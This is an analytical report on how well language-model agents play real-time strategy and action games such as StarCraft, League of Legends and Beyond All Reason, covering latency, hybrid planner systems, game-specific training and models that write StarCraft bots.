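In 2025, language models seemed to play StarCraft fairly well. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 12 video games, including StarCraft II. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each won all four matches against the built-in AI at its Hard level, which is about as good as a Silver-league player by the placements given earlier. Three human novices won 33% of their matches.

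A 2024 model played at Silver level while much stronger models in 2026 played like beginners, mostly because the tests differed. Park and colleagues paused StarCraft II while the model was thinking. They gave it a written summary of the game instead of a picture, and a menu of 72 high-level commands for training units, constructing buildings, attacking or retreating. Ordinary code then carried out the clicks.

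A match in this set-up could last up to 1,000 steps, and the model gave five commands at each step. A model that thought for ten seconds per step could therefore spend almost three hours on a match without losing any game time. So the 100% shows that GPT-4o could choose a sensible order to build things in, but not that it could have beaten a Silver player in an ordinary game.

Four matches are also very few. A system with a true win rate of 47% would win all four about 5% of the time. GPT-5, a newer model than GPT-4o, scored 25% under the same conditions, and GPT-4o's score dropped to 50% when it received screenshots as well as text. These differences may well be luck.

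Running the same agent on the same task with and without pauses is a much better way to measure the effect of pausing. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simple shooting game for up to four players. The paused version waited at every step until all the agents had answered, while the live versions advanced every 250 or 40 milliseconds whether or not they had.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 3.2 seconds to answer. On the single-player level, where the agent collects coins while gun turrets fire at it, Gemini scored 0.93 out of 1 when the game paused for its answers, 0.22 with the slower live clock and 0.16 with the faster one. Across all levels, the share of its shots that hit a valid target fell from 82% with pauses to 23% at the fastest setting.

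Wang and colleagues also wrote a simple rule-based bot that answers almost instantly. It scored 0.37 on the single-player level under every clock setting. Gemini did far better than the bot with pauses but worse without them, so a forecaster who saw only the paused scores would wrongly conclude that Gemini was the better player in real time.

This game probably exaggerates the harm from delay. A character does nothing on any step without a new command, so with a 3.2-second delay and 250-millisecond steps, Gemini's character acted on only about one step in 13. In StarCraft, by contrast, soldiers keep following their last order. All the models also played with their thinking mode off, and they were not the newest available.

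*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models on 50 short tasks. Thirty are tasks on imitation websites, such as winning a live auction, and 20 are simple games like Snake and Tetris. The table compares these results with those of Wang and colleagues, whose live scores come from the slower clock.

| Agent | Test | Score with pauses | Score with the clock running |
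|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | Tang and colleagues | 70% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | Tang and colleagues | 70% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | Tang and colleagues | 58% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Wang and colleagues, single player | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | Wang and colleagues, single player | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Rule-based bot | Wang and colleagues, single player | 0.37 | 0.37 |

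GPT-6 Astra was the best of the 12 models that Tang and colleagues tested in real time. It completed about 43% of the tasks on average, and 36% of them on all three attempts. On the games alone, the best agent succeeded 31.7% of the time, compared with 72% for ordinary people recruited online. Some of these games were as simple as steering a snake towards apples. The people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

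The result was the opposite on the websites, where Astra completed 52% of the tasks and the humans 7%, apparently because people needed longer to make sense of unfamiliar rules. So a deadline favours humans when the situation is easy to understand but changes quickly, and a fight in StarCraft is much more like that than an online auction is.

In this test, Astra scored about the same on average at high effort (42.7%) as at low effort (42.0%), probably because the extra thinking added only about 0.65 seconds to each reply. Its replies took 3.3 seconds at low effort, less than half the 7.47 seconds measured in League of Legends. Tang and colleagues had shrunk the screenshots to save time, and their test differed in other ways too. Since the delay depends on the whole set-up, including the harness and the network connection, a forecaster can't treat 7.47 seconds as a fixed property of the model.

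### How well agents plan when they have time

To test whether delay is the only thing holding agents back in strategy games, Kim and colleagues paused Beyond All Reason while the agent produced each reply. In full matches, the agent decided once per minute of game time, and the harness steered groups of soldiers between decisions.

The best model in the test, Gemini 3.7 Flash, won all 30 of its one-against-one games against the weakest of three built-in opponents, 43% against the middle one and 30% against the strongest. People using the same interface, which doesn't require quick hands, won all ten of their games at each level. The samples are small, but the gap is clear. Against the middle opponent, the plausible range for the win rate is 27% to 61% for Gemini and at least 72% for people.

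The gap between Gemini and human players widened when there were more players in the game. In a free-for-all with three built-in opponents, Gemini won 20%, 7% and 0% of its games at the three difficulty levels, while humans won 100%, 100% and 70%. Gemini also struggled to defend a commander against waves of attackers, even though it knew beforehand what each wave would contain. At the hardest level, it succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 60% for humans. No other model succeeded at that level.

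The agents mostly lacked skill in using an army. In the duels against the weakest opponent, Grok 4.6 gathered at least as many resources as Gemini and kept at least as strong a force. Yet it won fewer duels, built less advanced soldiers and destroyed fewer enemies. Swerdlow saw a similar pattern in Brood War, where agents often had a working economy but wasted their soldiers.

The test didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so the strongest agents might do better. Gemini won between 17% and 100% of duels against the weakest opponent, depending on which of four harnesses (the software around the model) it used. Some of what looks like poor strategy by a model may therefore be caused by its harness.

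### How much of the gap is delay

Tang and colleagues' results on short tasks give a rough estimate of how many failures come from time pressure. Claude Opus 5 failed 86% of the tasks with the clock running and 30% with pauses, so pausing removed about two-thirds of its failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, pausing removed a little over half. The remaining failures had other causes, such as misreading a rule or clicking in the wrong place.

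The same team had a model sort 2,326 failed live runs by main cause. It attributed 41% to poor handling of time: 19% to reasoning for too long, 13% to acting when the agent should have waited or waiting when it should have acted, and 9% to losing track of what had changed. In the board game Gomoku, with a limit of ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds checking its first move and ran out of time. This was partly a failure of judgement, since the model knew about the limit.

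Poor strategy probably accounts for a larger share of the failures in StarCraft. Even with unlimited time to decide, Kim and colleagues' best agent lost more than half its games to a middling computer opponent. In Brood War, Swerdlow found that Codex timed its attacks much better and coordinated its copies when a human gave it some direction. The advice didn't make the model faster, so the improvement suggests that even a slow agent could have carried out better strategies, though Swerdlow observed only a few games and didn't run an experiment.

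Aim is also a problem in League of Legends. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the fastest model in Yu's test, at 2.81 seconds a reply, but it completed only 5.6% of the tasks at that setting. In one run it kept clicking on the wrong parts of the shop window and finished at level 1. In another it made 101 right-clicks in 104 actions and was still level 1 after more than six minutes. The limit of 100 replies also put fast models at a disadvantage, and often stopped DeepSeek with about a third of its time left. But it had achieved so little by then that more time would probably not have helped much.

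These causes also make one another worse, so they don't add up neatly to 100%. An agent with a ten-second delay can't tell during a match whether its attack failed because the plan was bad or because the orders came late. A good player who knew about the delay would choose a plan that needs few quick decisions, such as building a large army behind strong defences, but none of the agents seems to have managed this.

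In the cleanest experiment, the same agent would play full StarCraft or League of Legends matches against the same opponent with and without pauses. None of these six tests does that. The evidence so far suggests that delay alone is enough to keep present agents from expert level, but that they would still be well below that level without it. Reducing the delay, which a later section covers, would therefore solve only part of the problem.

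### Whether the scores show a trend

None of the six tests can show how fast these scores are rising. Swerdlow and Yu each published a single round of results, and the others compare different models under one set of conditions rather than tracking progress over time.

Comparisons of older and newer models on the same test don't show clear improvement. GPT-6 Astra completed 42% of Tang and colleagues' tasks at low effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 18%, but Sol may be a smaller kind of model rather than an earlier version of Astra. In League of Legends, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than GPT-6 Astra despite its higher version number. Anthropic's models show no sign of a jump either. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both completed about 15% of Tang and colleagues' tasks. Taken at face value, Park and colleagues' StarCraft II results even suggest that models got worse between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

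Swerdlow noticed that older models tended to treat Brood War as a turn-based game and lost their bases while they were thinking, whereas newer ones took more account of the time thinking takes. This impression is encouraging but not quantified.

The scores are also slightly out of date. The newest models in the six tests include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, existed by December 2026 and may play better, so the scores are best read as a lower limit on what the leading models can do.

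Measuring a trend would take more runs than most of these tests use. With 36 runs per model, an improvement from 25% to 40% would be hard to tell from luck. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 150 runs of each model. To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat those runs on at least three dates with the same harness, game version and opponents. The opponents matter because if everyone in next year's Brood War tournament has improved equally, the average win rate will still be 50%.

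## Methods for making agents fast and skilled enough

Language-model agents reply too slowly for real-time games, and they use their armies badly even when they have time to think. A method that takes an agent to expert level has to fix both problems.

Developers could wait for faster models. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) estimated how much that would help by slowing the tasks down. GPT-6 Astra, at its extra-high reasoning setting, passed 9% of 100 difficult real-time tasks at normal speed. It passed 17% when the tasks ran four times slower, 48% at 16 times slower, and 75% when they paused while it produced each reply. So if Astra became 16 times as fast, it would probably still fail about half of these tasks.

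Small models can reply in a fraction of a second, but they make worse decisions. In the shooting game that Wang and colleagues used, a small Qwen 3.5 model took about 0.1 seconds to answer. Even when the game paused for each decision, it averaged only 0.10 out of 1, while the much slower Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.87. Models built for quick decisions lose little when the game runs without pauses. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), one that took 1.09 seconds per decision had a progress score of 39.8 with pauses and 38.2 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

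Many researchers therefore divide the work between a slow part that plans and a fast part that acts.

### Letting scripts carry out the plan

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi et al., 2023) presents TextStarCraft II, an early system that lets language models play whole matches from text descriptions of the game. The model makes the large decisions, such as which soldiers to train, what to build and when to attack. Python scripts decide where each building goes and which enemy each soldier shoots.

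The model doesn't have to reply at every step, because the system uses a technique called chain of summarization:

1. Simple rules shorten each observation to its most important facts.
2. After K observations, the model summarises the whole period, considers what the opponent is doing and writes K actions.
3. The program puts these actions in a queue and carries out one per step while it collects the next K observations.

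A larger K means fewer replies, but the last action in the queue is then based on older information.

The method was still far too slow for live play with large models. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (Ahn, Kim and Choi, 2025) later reported that TextStarCraft II called its model 636 times in a 20-minute game, at 12.1 seconds a call. The calls took more than two hours in total, so the agent could keep up only if the game paused.

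GPT-4 won 12 of 20 games against the level 5 built-in AI, which is about as good as a Silver player. GPT-3.5 won 11 at that level but only 8% of its games at level 6. For live matches against people, Ma and colleagues used a much smaller Qwen model that could run on a home computer. They had trained it on records of GPT-3.5's games.

| Human opponent | Rating | Games the agent won |
|---|---|---|
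| Professional | 5,918 | 0 of 10 |
| Grandmaster | 5,001 | 0 of 10 |
| Gold player | 2,556 | 5 of 10 |
| New player | none | 10 of 10 |

Winning five games out of ten is consistent with a true win rate from 19% to 81%. By the rating formula given earlier, that range puts the agent within about 500 points of the Gold player and at least 1,900 points below the Grandmaster.

Much of this skill probably came from the scripts. The small model mostly produced large numbers of one type of soldier, the stalker, yet it won 8 of 20 games against level 5, a result not clearly worse than GPT-3.5's. A simple plan and competent scripts were apparently enough to match a Gold player.

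But the scripts couldn't win without sensible decisions from the model. A version of Llama 2 with the same scripts and the same kind of training won only 1 of 20 games. GPT-3.5 won none of its games against level 5 with a simple prompt, but won half of them with a longer prompt that had it analyze the match. The scripts seem to limit how well the agent can play, and the model's decisions determine how close it gets to that limit.

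### Better plans with the same kind of scripts

Ahn, Kim and Choi's own system, HIMA, makes far fewer calls. They trained three small language models on records of professional games, each on matches with a different kind of army. During a match, each model generates a plan for the next three minutes, with a rationale. A general model, GPT-4o mini, then compares the proposals and combines them into one plan. If more than ten enemy units come into view, HIMA discards that plan and the three models generate new proposals.

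HIMA made 11 calls in a 20-minute game, each taking 22.5 seconds, for a total of about four minutes. As Protoss, it won 82% of its games against level 7 Zerg opponents, the strongest that don't cheat. GPT-4o mini is a small model, so the improvement over TextStarCraft II came mainly from the method. A single larger model trained on the same human games, under the same planner, won 20% of its games.

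HIMA learned to plan, but scripts still controlled its soldiers, and its results with other races suggest that this held it back. It won 48% to 82% of its level 7 games as Protoss, depending on the opponent's race, but only 0% to 10% as Terran. Ahn and colleagues suspect that Terran did worse because its soldiers need more careful individual control.

The system in *Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model even less often. A behaviour tree (a branching set of rules) chooses the actions, and the language model adjusts those rules only when a human player asks for a change. In one game, the player said "I want to play a sky army style", and the model suggested switching to particular flying units.

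Twelve people each played six games against the level 6 AI, three with the system and three without. Novices benefited most, but there were only four of them. Since a person directs the strategy and can also use the mouse and keyboard, these games are weak evidence about how well an agent would play alone.

### Two models at different speeds

A second model can replace the scripts. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran two language models in parallel, a combination they call AgileThinker. One plans for the long term without interruption. Near the end of each game step, the other looks at the latest situation, reads the first model's unfinished reasoning and chooses an action.

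They tested the pair in three simple games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake and cooking with a partner. When they cut the time per step to an eighth, the score of the planner alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while the pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. When they made the games harder instead, the score of the quick model alone fell from 0.89 to 0.15, and the pair's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

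These results support combining two models, but the time pressure was mild. Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens, and even the shortest step allowed 4,000 of them. At 64 tokens a second, that is about a minute, much longer than a player can spend on most StarCraft decisions.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Latent Bridge*, tested agents at a more realistic speed. Their fast model chose an action every 67 milliseconds, and a slow model advised it about once a second. In Ms. Pac-Man, the fast model scored 273 alone, 401 with written advice, and 628 when a small trained network passed it the slow model's internal signals directly. But in River Raid, where the player flies a plane past obstacles and enemies, it scored 994 alone and no more than 639 with either kind of help. Li and Shi conclude that linking the models is useful only where slow reasoning matters more than quick reactions. Both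 matter in StarCraft, so advice would probably help with the economy but could hurt play during a fight.

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test of a two-model system. Its fast model, JEV, chooses from a list of possible commands, which usually takes 0.42 seconds. Its slower model, GPT-6 Astra, writes a new plan about once a minute, which usually takes 27.6 seconds. Neither model had extra training on StarCraft, and the full matches did not pause while the models worked.

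JEV couldn't win alone, even against level 2. A second base costs 400 minerals, and the harness offered it as an option only when JEV could afford it. JEV kept buying cheaper things, so it never had more than 335 minerals and stayed on one base for the whole 20 minutes. In the combined system, GPT-6 can tell the harness to save for a base, and the harness then hides less important purchases until there are enough minerals.

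The table compares the three systems when playing Protoss against Zerg.

| Opponent | TextStarCraft II (2023) | HIMA (2025) | JEV-Star (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 12 of 20 | 92% | 1 of 1 |
| Level 6 | 8% | 84% | 1 of 1 |
| Level 7 | not reported | 82% | 2 of 2 |
| Level 8 (sees the hidden map) | not reported | 68% | 0 of 1 |
| Level 10 | not reported | 16% | not reported |

The game didn't pause while JEV-Star chose its actions, which makes its results more impressive than they look, but they are weak evidence because they come from so few games. In three years, these systems went from beating Silver-level programs about half the time to occasionally beating Platinum-level ones, which is still far from professional play.

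### One combat decision in milliseconds

Suppose enemy soldiers attack and the fight lasts ten seconds. The table traces how two agents decide to retreat. The first is Astra alone, with the average delay of 7,470 milliseconds that Yu measured at low effort in League of Legends. The second has JEV-Star's typical delays and sends its fast model one request a second, the most JEV-Star allows. Both agents are halfway between observations when the attack begins.

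| Time after the attack begins | Astra alone | Planner with a fast model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Still working on an earlier view | Between two requests |
| 500 ms | Still working | Fast model receives the new situation, and the planner starts a new plan |
| 922 ms | Still working | Fast model orders a retreat |
| 3,735 ms | Finishes its earlier reply and sees the attack | Has given three orders |
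| 10,000 ms | Fight ends without a new order | Has given ten orders |
| 11,205 ms | Orders a retreat | Watching for the next attack |
| 28,101 ms | Working on a later view | The new plan arrives |

During the fight, the fast model has to follow a plan that the slow model wrote before the attack. So the plan needs to include instructions for situations that might arise, such as "retreat if the enemy has more soldiers".

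Ten orders in ten seconds would be enough to save an army but not to control each soldier well. A controller like Li and Shi's could make about 150 decisions in that time. It could also react in less than 100 milliseconds, so it would have to slow down to meet the 200-millisecond minimum in the League of Legends criteria set out earlier.

JEV-Star also shows that faster decisions don't guarantee good ones. In a separate test on 35 small battle maps, the game waited for the models and JEV gave orders to individual soldiers. The combined system won only 7 of 105 battles. Good players move a soldier away from nearby enemies while its weapon reloads. JEV had 930 clear chances to do this, but it did so only 63 times and kept attacking 794 times.

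A controller trained for the game might do better. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskFrame, which combines a language-model planner with a small network that presses keys at every step of Minecraft. It killed its targets in 51% of attempts, compared with 31% for a single trained model that handled both jobs. PUBG already has a computer teammate that divides the work in a similar way. In both cases, however, a component other than the language model does the fighting.

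### Training a language model on StarCraft

Game-specific training can put more of the skill into the language model itself. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SC2Arena, a StarCraft II test in which the model gives orders to individual soldiers. The paper's agent, StarEvolve, has a planner that writes commands in ordinary language and an executor that turns them into exact orders. Two checkers send back commands that break the rules or that the agent lacks the resources to carry out.

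StarEvolve learns from games it has won, but not from every choice in them. It scores each action by what happened over the next 20 steps, or about 30 seconds:

score = Σ 0.95^k × (total at step k − total now), for k = 1 to 20

The total combines measures such as the value of the agent's units and buildings and the number of its soldiers and workers. If an action immediately raises the total by 1 and the total stays there, the action scores 12.2. If the rise comes after 15 seconds, the action scores only 5.2, and a rise after 40 seconds adds nothing. The method therefore favours quick gains and could undervalue scouting or research whose benefits come later.

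Training on the best-scoring actions raised the win rate of a small Qwen model from 55% to 73% against the stronger of two built-in opponents. The share of its orders that the game could carry out rose from 48% to 85%, so fewer invalid orders, rather than better strategy, may explain much of the improvement. Some of the training games also seem to have come from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. If so, the small model was partly copying a better player.

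Shen and colleagues report much better results for StarEvolve than TextStarCraft II does for its agents, but the comparison may be unfair. They number their Harder and Very Hard opponents 6 and 7, whereas TextStarCraft II gives those names to levels 5 and 6. StarEvolve also used about 1,400 tokens for each decision, which covered only about 1.5 seconds of the match. Keeping up would require processing more than 900 tokens a second, so the game probably paused while it decided.

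This falls far short of AlphaStar's training, in which hundreds of saved opponents exposed its weaknesses. StarEvolve shows that training can make a small model roughly as good as a large one, but it gives little evidence that the same method could make a model better than the players it learns from.

### Learning through written advice

An agent can also improve without any change to the model. *TEXTCRAFT* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in TextCraft, a small strategy game played entirely in text, in which thinking time doesn't count. Eighteen models played 900 games. Astra won 96 of its 100 games, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 4. The weakest models understood the descriptions of the game almost as well as the strongest, but had trouble choosing what to do.

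Artiles and colleagues then had Haiku play four simple programs. After each round of four games, a stronger model read the records and wrote a handbook with at most eight pieces of advice. Haiku had lost all ten of its tournament games against Claude Sonnet 5. After 12 rounds, or 48 games, it won 55% of its games against Sonnet. With a handbook written from the rules alone, Haiku won no games.

Haiku still lost every game to Claude Opus 5, which changed its play when Haiku's opening began to work. The lessons also depended on the practice opponent. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, won 79% of its games against a group of language models after practising against a program that built only one kind of soldier. It won 29% after practising against a program that built a different kind. A professional would adapt much better than Opus, so a handbook alone is unlikely to produce an expert, though it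 could give a fast model a good opening.

*The World Won't Wait* (2026) applies the same idea to games that keep running. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds to reply and scored 1.51 when playing live, while the quicker JEV scored 13.51. The slow model therefore studies a fast model's failures between attempts, when speed doesn't matter. In *STRATA* (2026), an agent similarly reviews each match of the strategy game Red Alert and tests its lessons in later matches before condensing them into notes.

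TextCraft also found that communication can hurt a team of agents, which matters for anyone planning a League of Legends team of five. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 played as a team against another Astra and Fable who couldn't talk to each other. The pair that could talk lost 18 of 24 games, often because they agreed to save for an expensive building while their armies fell behind. When Artiles and colleagues replayed three of the losses and changed the messages so that one player objected to the plan, the pair that could talk won all three.

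### Models trained to play many games from the screen

Several companies are training models to play many games by looking at the screen and using ordinary controls. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 follows instructions in games such as No Man's Sky. ByteDance has built Game-TARS and Lumine. Nvidia's NitroGen plays games including The Witcher 3 and Rocket League, but does not take language instructions. A planner could use these models to act quickly. However, *Apprentice* (2026) objects that Game-TARS and Lumine still depend heavily on software designed for particular games.

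Training of this kind helps with delay. Luo and colleagues report on Gamer, a model trained on about 2,400 hours of recorded play. When the games no longer paused for the models to respond, Gamer's average score across four sets of games fell by 4.4 points, to 29.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6.

A model can also learn to allow for its own slowness. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) trained a small model on 395 browser games. While the model chose its next actions, the game ran for three seconds on actions the model had already chosen, so the model had to learn to predict the situation three seconds ahead. This is a good solution when the game is predictable, but a human opponent can do something unexpected in those three seconds.

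It is less clear how much a model can learn about StarCraft or League of Legends from other games. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment with 120 combinations of model size and training data. Skill with the controls carried over to many games, but knowledge of a particular game helped only in that game and similar ones. So training on other games might fix the poor aim that Yu saw in League of Legends without teaching an agent when to fight.

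*MOBA-VL* (2026) comes closer to the target by training a model on Honor of Kings. Its developers recorded about 1,000 minutes of people playing and trained a network to infer players' actions from video. They then used that network to label another 24 hours of livestreams. All the recordings show the same hero, Daji. This dataset is tiny compared with the 971,000 games that AlphaStar learned from, but developers could label far more online videos in the same way.

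### Whether a hybrid's win should count

A hybrid agent may win because of the part that isn't a language model. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) gives an example from a shooting game. When a small language model chose every action, it either fired no shots or missed with all of them. When it chose only a target, about once a second, and fixed rules aimed and fired, all of the system's shots hit, even though the model had not learned to shoot.

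The objection is weaker for strategy. JEV could not beat a level 2 opponent alone, but with GPT-6's plans it beat a level 7 opponent. The researchers improved other parts of the system at the same time, so the plans may not account for all of the improvement. However, the records show that the plans solved the problem of saving for a second base. Both parts of a system like this may be necessary, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

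The League of Legends criteria settle the matter by asking which part chooses the movements, targets and abilities.

| Design | Counts as direct play? | Counts as game-specific training? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model plans, scripts fight | No | No |
| Language model plans, a conventional network trained on the game fights | No | No |
| Language model plans, a fast general language model fights | Yes | Not needed |
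| Language model trained on the game does both | No | Yes, if it keeps 90% of its score on general tests |
| General language model uses notes from up to 1,000 practice games | Yes | Not needed |

JEV-Star would fail even if it beat a champion, because ordinary code carries out much of the fighting in its full matches. For the second column, the criteria should also require that the trained language model itself choose the movements, targets and abilities. The earlier wording for game-specific training requires only that the trained model keep its general abilities, so a company could meet it with a language model that plans while a conventional network does the fighting.

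Someone who wants to count hybrids could instead use the replacement test described earlier, which swaps in a much weaker language model. If each version plays 50 games against the same strong amateurs, a drop in win rate from 70% to 40% would be about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

Forecasters should give a higher probability to a question that counts every hybrid than to one that counts only direct play by a language model, because a company could add a language model to a system like OpenAI Five. The answer to the broader question would depend mostly on whether anyone wanted to pay for such a hybrid.

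## Language models that write game-playing programs

JEV-Star already leaves much of the fighting to ordinary code. In bot writing, the language model writes a program that plays the whole match, so the model can spend ten minutes on a decision without delaying play.

Brood War runs at about 24 frames a second, so each frame lasts about 42 milliseconds. A program can read the positions of all the units its side can see, apply its rules and send orders within a single frame. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, Astra took 11.2 seconds to order a retreat when playing directly, while a program with a rule for retreating could order one almost at once.

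A program also applies its rules every time. JEV seldom moved its soldiers out of danger while their weapons reloaded, but if a model writes a rule for this into a program, the program will follow it throughout a battle. However, the program can't call the model when an opponent does something the rules don't cover.

### A first test in a simpler game

LLM Skirmish, a benchmark from February 2026, uses a version of Screeps, a strategy game that people play by writing JavaScript. Each side starts with one soldier, three workers and a building that produces units, and tries to destroy the other side's building. A match lasts at most 2,000 frames, and each program can run for up to one second per frame.

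Five models each wrote a program, and the programs played one another over five rounds. After each round, the models could read their match records and revise their code. To measure whether the programs improved, the researchers also simulated matches between all 125 programs from five such tournaments.

| Model | Wins–losses | Change in the programs' win rate after round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85–15 | +20% by round 5 |
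| GPT 5.2 | 68–32 | +7% by round 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39–61 | +6% by round 5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 32–68 | +16% by round 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26–74 | From 70% to an average of 15% in rounds 2–5 |

Opus often wrote programs whose soldiers shot while backing away, the technique that JEV so rarely used.

Gemini's first programs were short and aggressive, and they won more often than any other model's. Gemini then read more of the match records than the other models did before revising its code, and LLM Skirmish suggests that all this text may have made its work worse. One of GPT 5.2's second-round programs won 89% of its simulated matches, but a much more elaborate one from the fifth round, with 39 helper functions, ranked in the bottom tenth of all programs. So extra time and feedback can make a program worse, unless the model tests each new version and keeps the old one when it was better.

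### One hour to write a StarCraft bot

StarSkirmish, the one-hour test described earlier, lets models do that kind of testing in Brood War through practice games against programs written by people. Each model also gets the code of three simple demonstration bots and two standard libraries, one that predicts the result of a battle and one that analyses the map. Every game is Protoss against Protoss. Each model produces five bots, one in each of five separate runs.

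McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, published the first version in September and changed a good deal for the second in October.

| | Version 0.1, 26 September | Version 0.2, 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 9 |
| Harness | The same one for every model | Each developer's own coding tool |
| Reasoning effort | High | The highest available |
| Opponents | 9 competitive human-written bots, 3 demonstration bots and the other models' bots | 10 competitive human-written bots and 3 demonstration bots |
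| Score | A rating converted to a 0–100 scale | Percentage of games won |
| Leading models | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 roughly tied, with GPT-6 Sol also well ahead of the rest | GPT-6 Astra first, GPT-6.1 Sol second, then Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, all between 37 and 39 |

The two versions differ in too many ways to show whether models improved between September and October. Opus 5.5 went from a tie for first place to well behind Astra, even though the model hadn't changed. The change in its position must be due to the different harness, effort or scoring, or to luck.

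The scores also need some care. In the first version, Stardust, the best human-written bot, defined 100 and the weakest demonstration bot defined 0. McPheeters used the Elo system, in which the chance that a bot rated R beats one rated S is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

Suppose three reference bots are rated 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800. A new bot rated 1,600 would beat them 97%, 76% and 24% of the time, an average of 66%. By the same formula, the weakest reference bot averages 20% and the strongest 80%. The new bot's score is therefore 100 × (66 − 20) / (80 − 20), or about 76. That score can make the new bot seem close to the strongest reference bot, which would beat it about three times out of four.

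The second version's scores are plain win rates, but 3 of the 13 opponents are easy demonstration bots. A score of 38 is equivalent to beating 4.94 of the 13. If a model with that score wins every game against the demonstration bots, it beats the equivalent of only 1.94 of the ten serious opponents, a win rate of about 19%.

### What separates the better models

The best predictor of a model's score in the second version was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing those bots early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Meta's Muse Wonder Full, which came seventh, rarely or never played them. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

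Hard practice may well make bots better, but skill at programming could explain both the practice and the better bots, because a model that gets a working bot compiled in ten minutes has more time left to practise. The comparison includes only nine models, and McPheeters did not run an experiment in which some of them had to practise against weak opponents.

The 13 bots used for scoring are also the practice opponents. A model that studies Stardust for half an hour may find a trick that works only against Stardust. The benchmark still fairly compares models that all had this chance, but it would overstate how well their bots do against new opponents. Keeping a few opponents secret until the hour is over would fix this.

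The annual StarCraft contest at AIIDE, an academic conference on game AI, would be a harder test because a language model's bot could face programs it had never practised against. AIIDE's *Call for StarCraft AI Competition* invited entries for the contest's eighteenth edition in 2026.

Results varied between runs of the same model. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for Astra and 8 for Opus 5.5. A developer who wanted to win a match would therefore make many bots and enter the best one. The highest and lowest of five draws from a bell curve are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, which puts Astra's standard deviation at around 4 points. The best of 100 Astra runs would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of roughly ten points. That would be useful but not enough to equal the best human-written bots.

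Models with greater general ability won't necessarily write better bots. Across nine models, the correlation between StarSkirmish scores and a widely used index of general ability was only 0.26, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8. StarSkirmish scores correlated more strongly with results on olympiad programming problems.

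### How far behind the best bots

Astra's bots won about 19 of their 270 games (7%) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. No other model's bots did better.

By the Elo formula, a 7% win rate means a gap of about 450 points. If the games were independent, a bot with that win rate would win about one in 1,400 best-of-seven series.

The one-hour limit made the task harder than a normal contest in one respect. By comparison, the public code for Stardust, by Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen (bmnielsen), has a history of 2,123 saved changes. But the models had to prepare for only one race and three two-player maps, which made the task easier. McPheeters notes that real tournaments for human-written bots are significantly harder.

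### How good the human-written bots are

A bot that beat Stardust would still have to beat human players, who used to defeat bots easily. In 2017, the South Korean professional Song Byung-gu beat four bots 4–0 in a total of 27 minutes, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. One of the bots issued 19,000 actions a minute. Song called some of the bots' reactions "stunning" but thought they lost because they were too cautious.

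Nielsen released Stardust three years later, so Song's result is out of date. A contributor to *AI showmatch monster vs stardust* (2021), a forum thread about a match between two leading bots, guessed that the best ones would reach "at least C rank if not higher" on the human ladder, where C is the middle of seven grades. The contributor also mentioned recordings of professionals such as Soulkey losing to bots, but gave no scores or conditions. Professionals lose single games to unfamiliar opponents, so these recordings are weak evidence that the bots were near professional level.

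Newer results mostly compare bots with one another. *AIIDE 2023* lists win rates from a 2023 contest of 84.5% for BananaBrain, 83.4% for Stardust and 57.7% for PurpleWave. Results among these three were closer, and Stardust won 52% of its games against BananaBrain. Three years later, Stardust was still the best human-written bot in the first version of StarSkirmish. These results don't show how Stardust would do against a professional today, and nobody seems to have arranged a proper series to test that.

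Ratings from games between bots can't fill that gap, because people beat bots in ways that other bots don't. The forum contributor said a player could defeat even some of the best bots by building ten defensive structures and then attacking with fast, fully upgraded soldiers, but might lose badly to them in an ordinary long game. Nielsen says Stardust is mostly optimized for contests between programs, which is another reason to expect weaknesses that only people would look for.

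Even bots exploit one another's habits. Before the 2021 match between Stardust and Monster, Monster's developer chose an unusual opening because it had won most often against Stardust. Stardust also never built the flying units that counter one of Monster's usual attacks. A professional with 50 practice games would find this kind of habit quickly.

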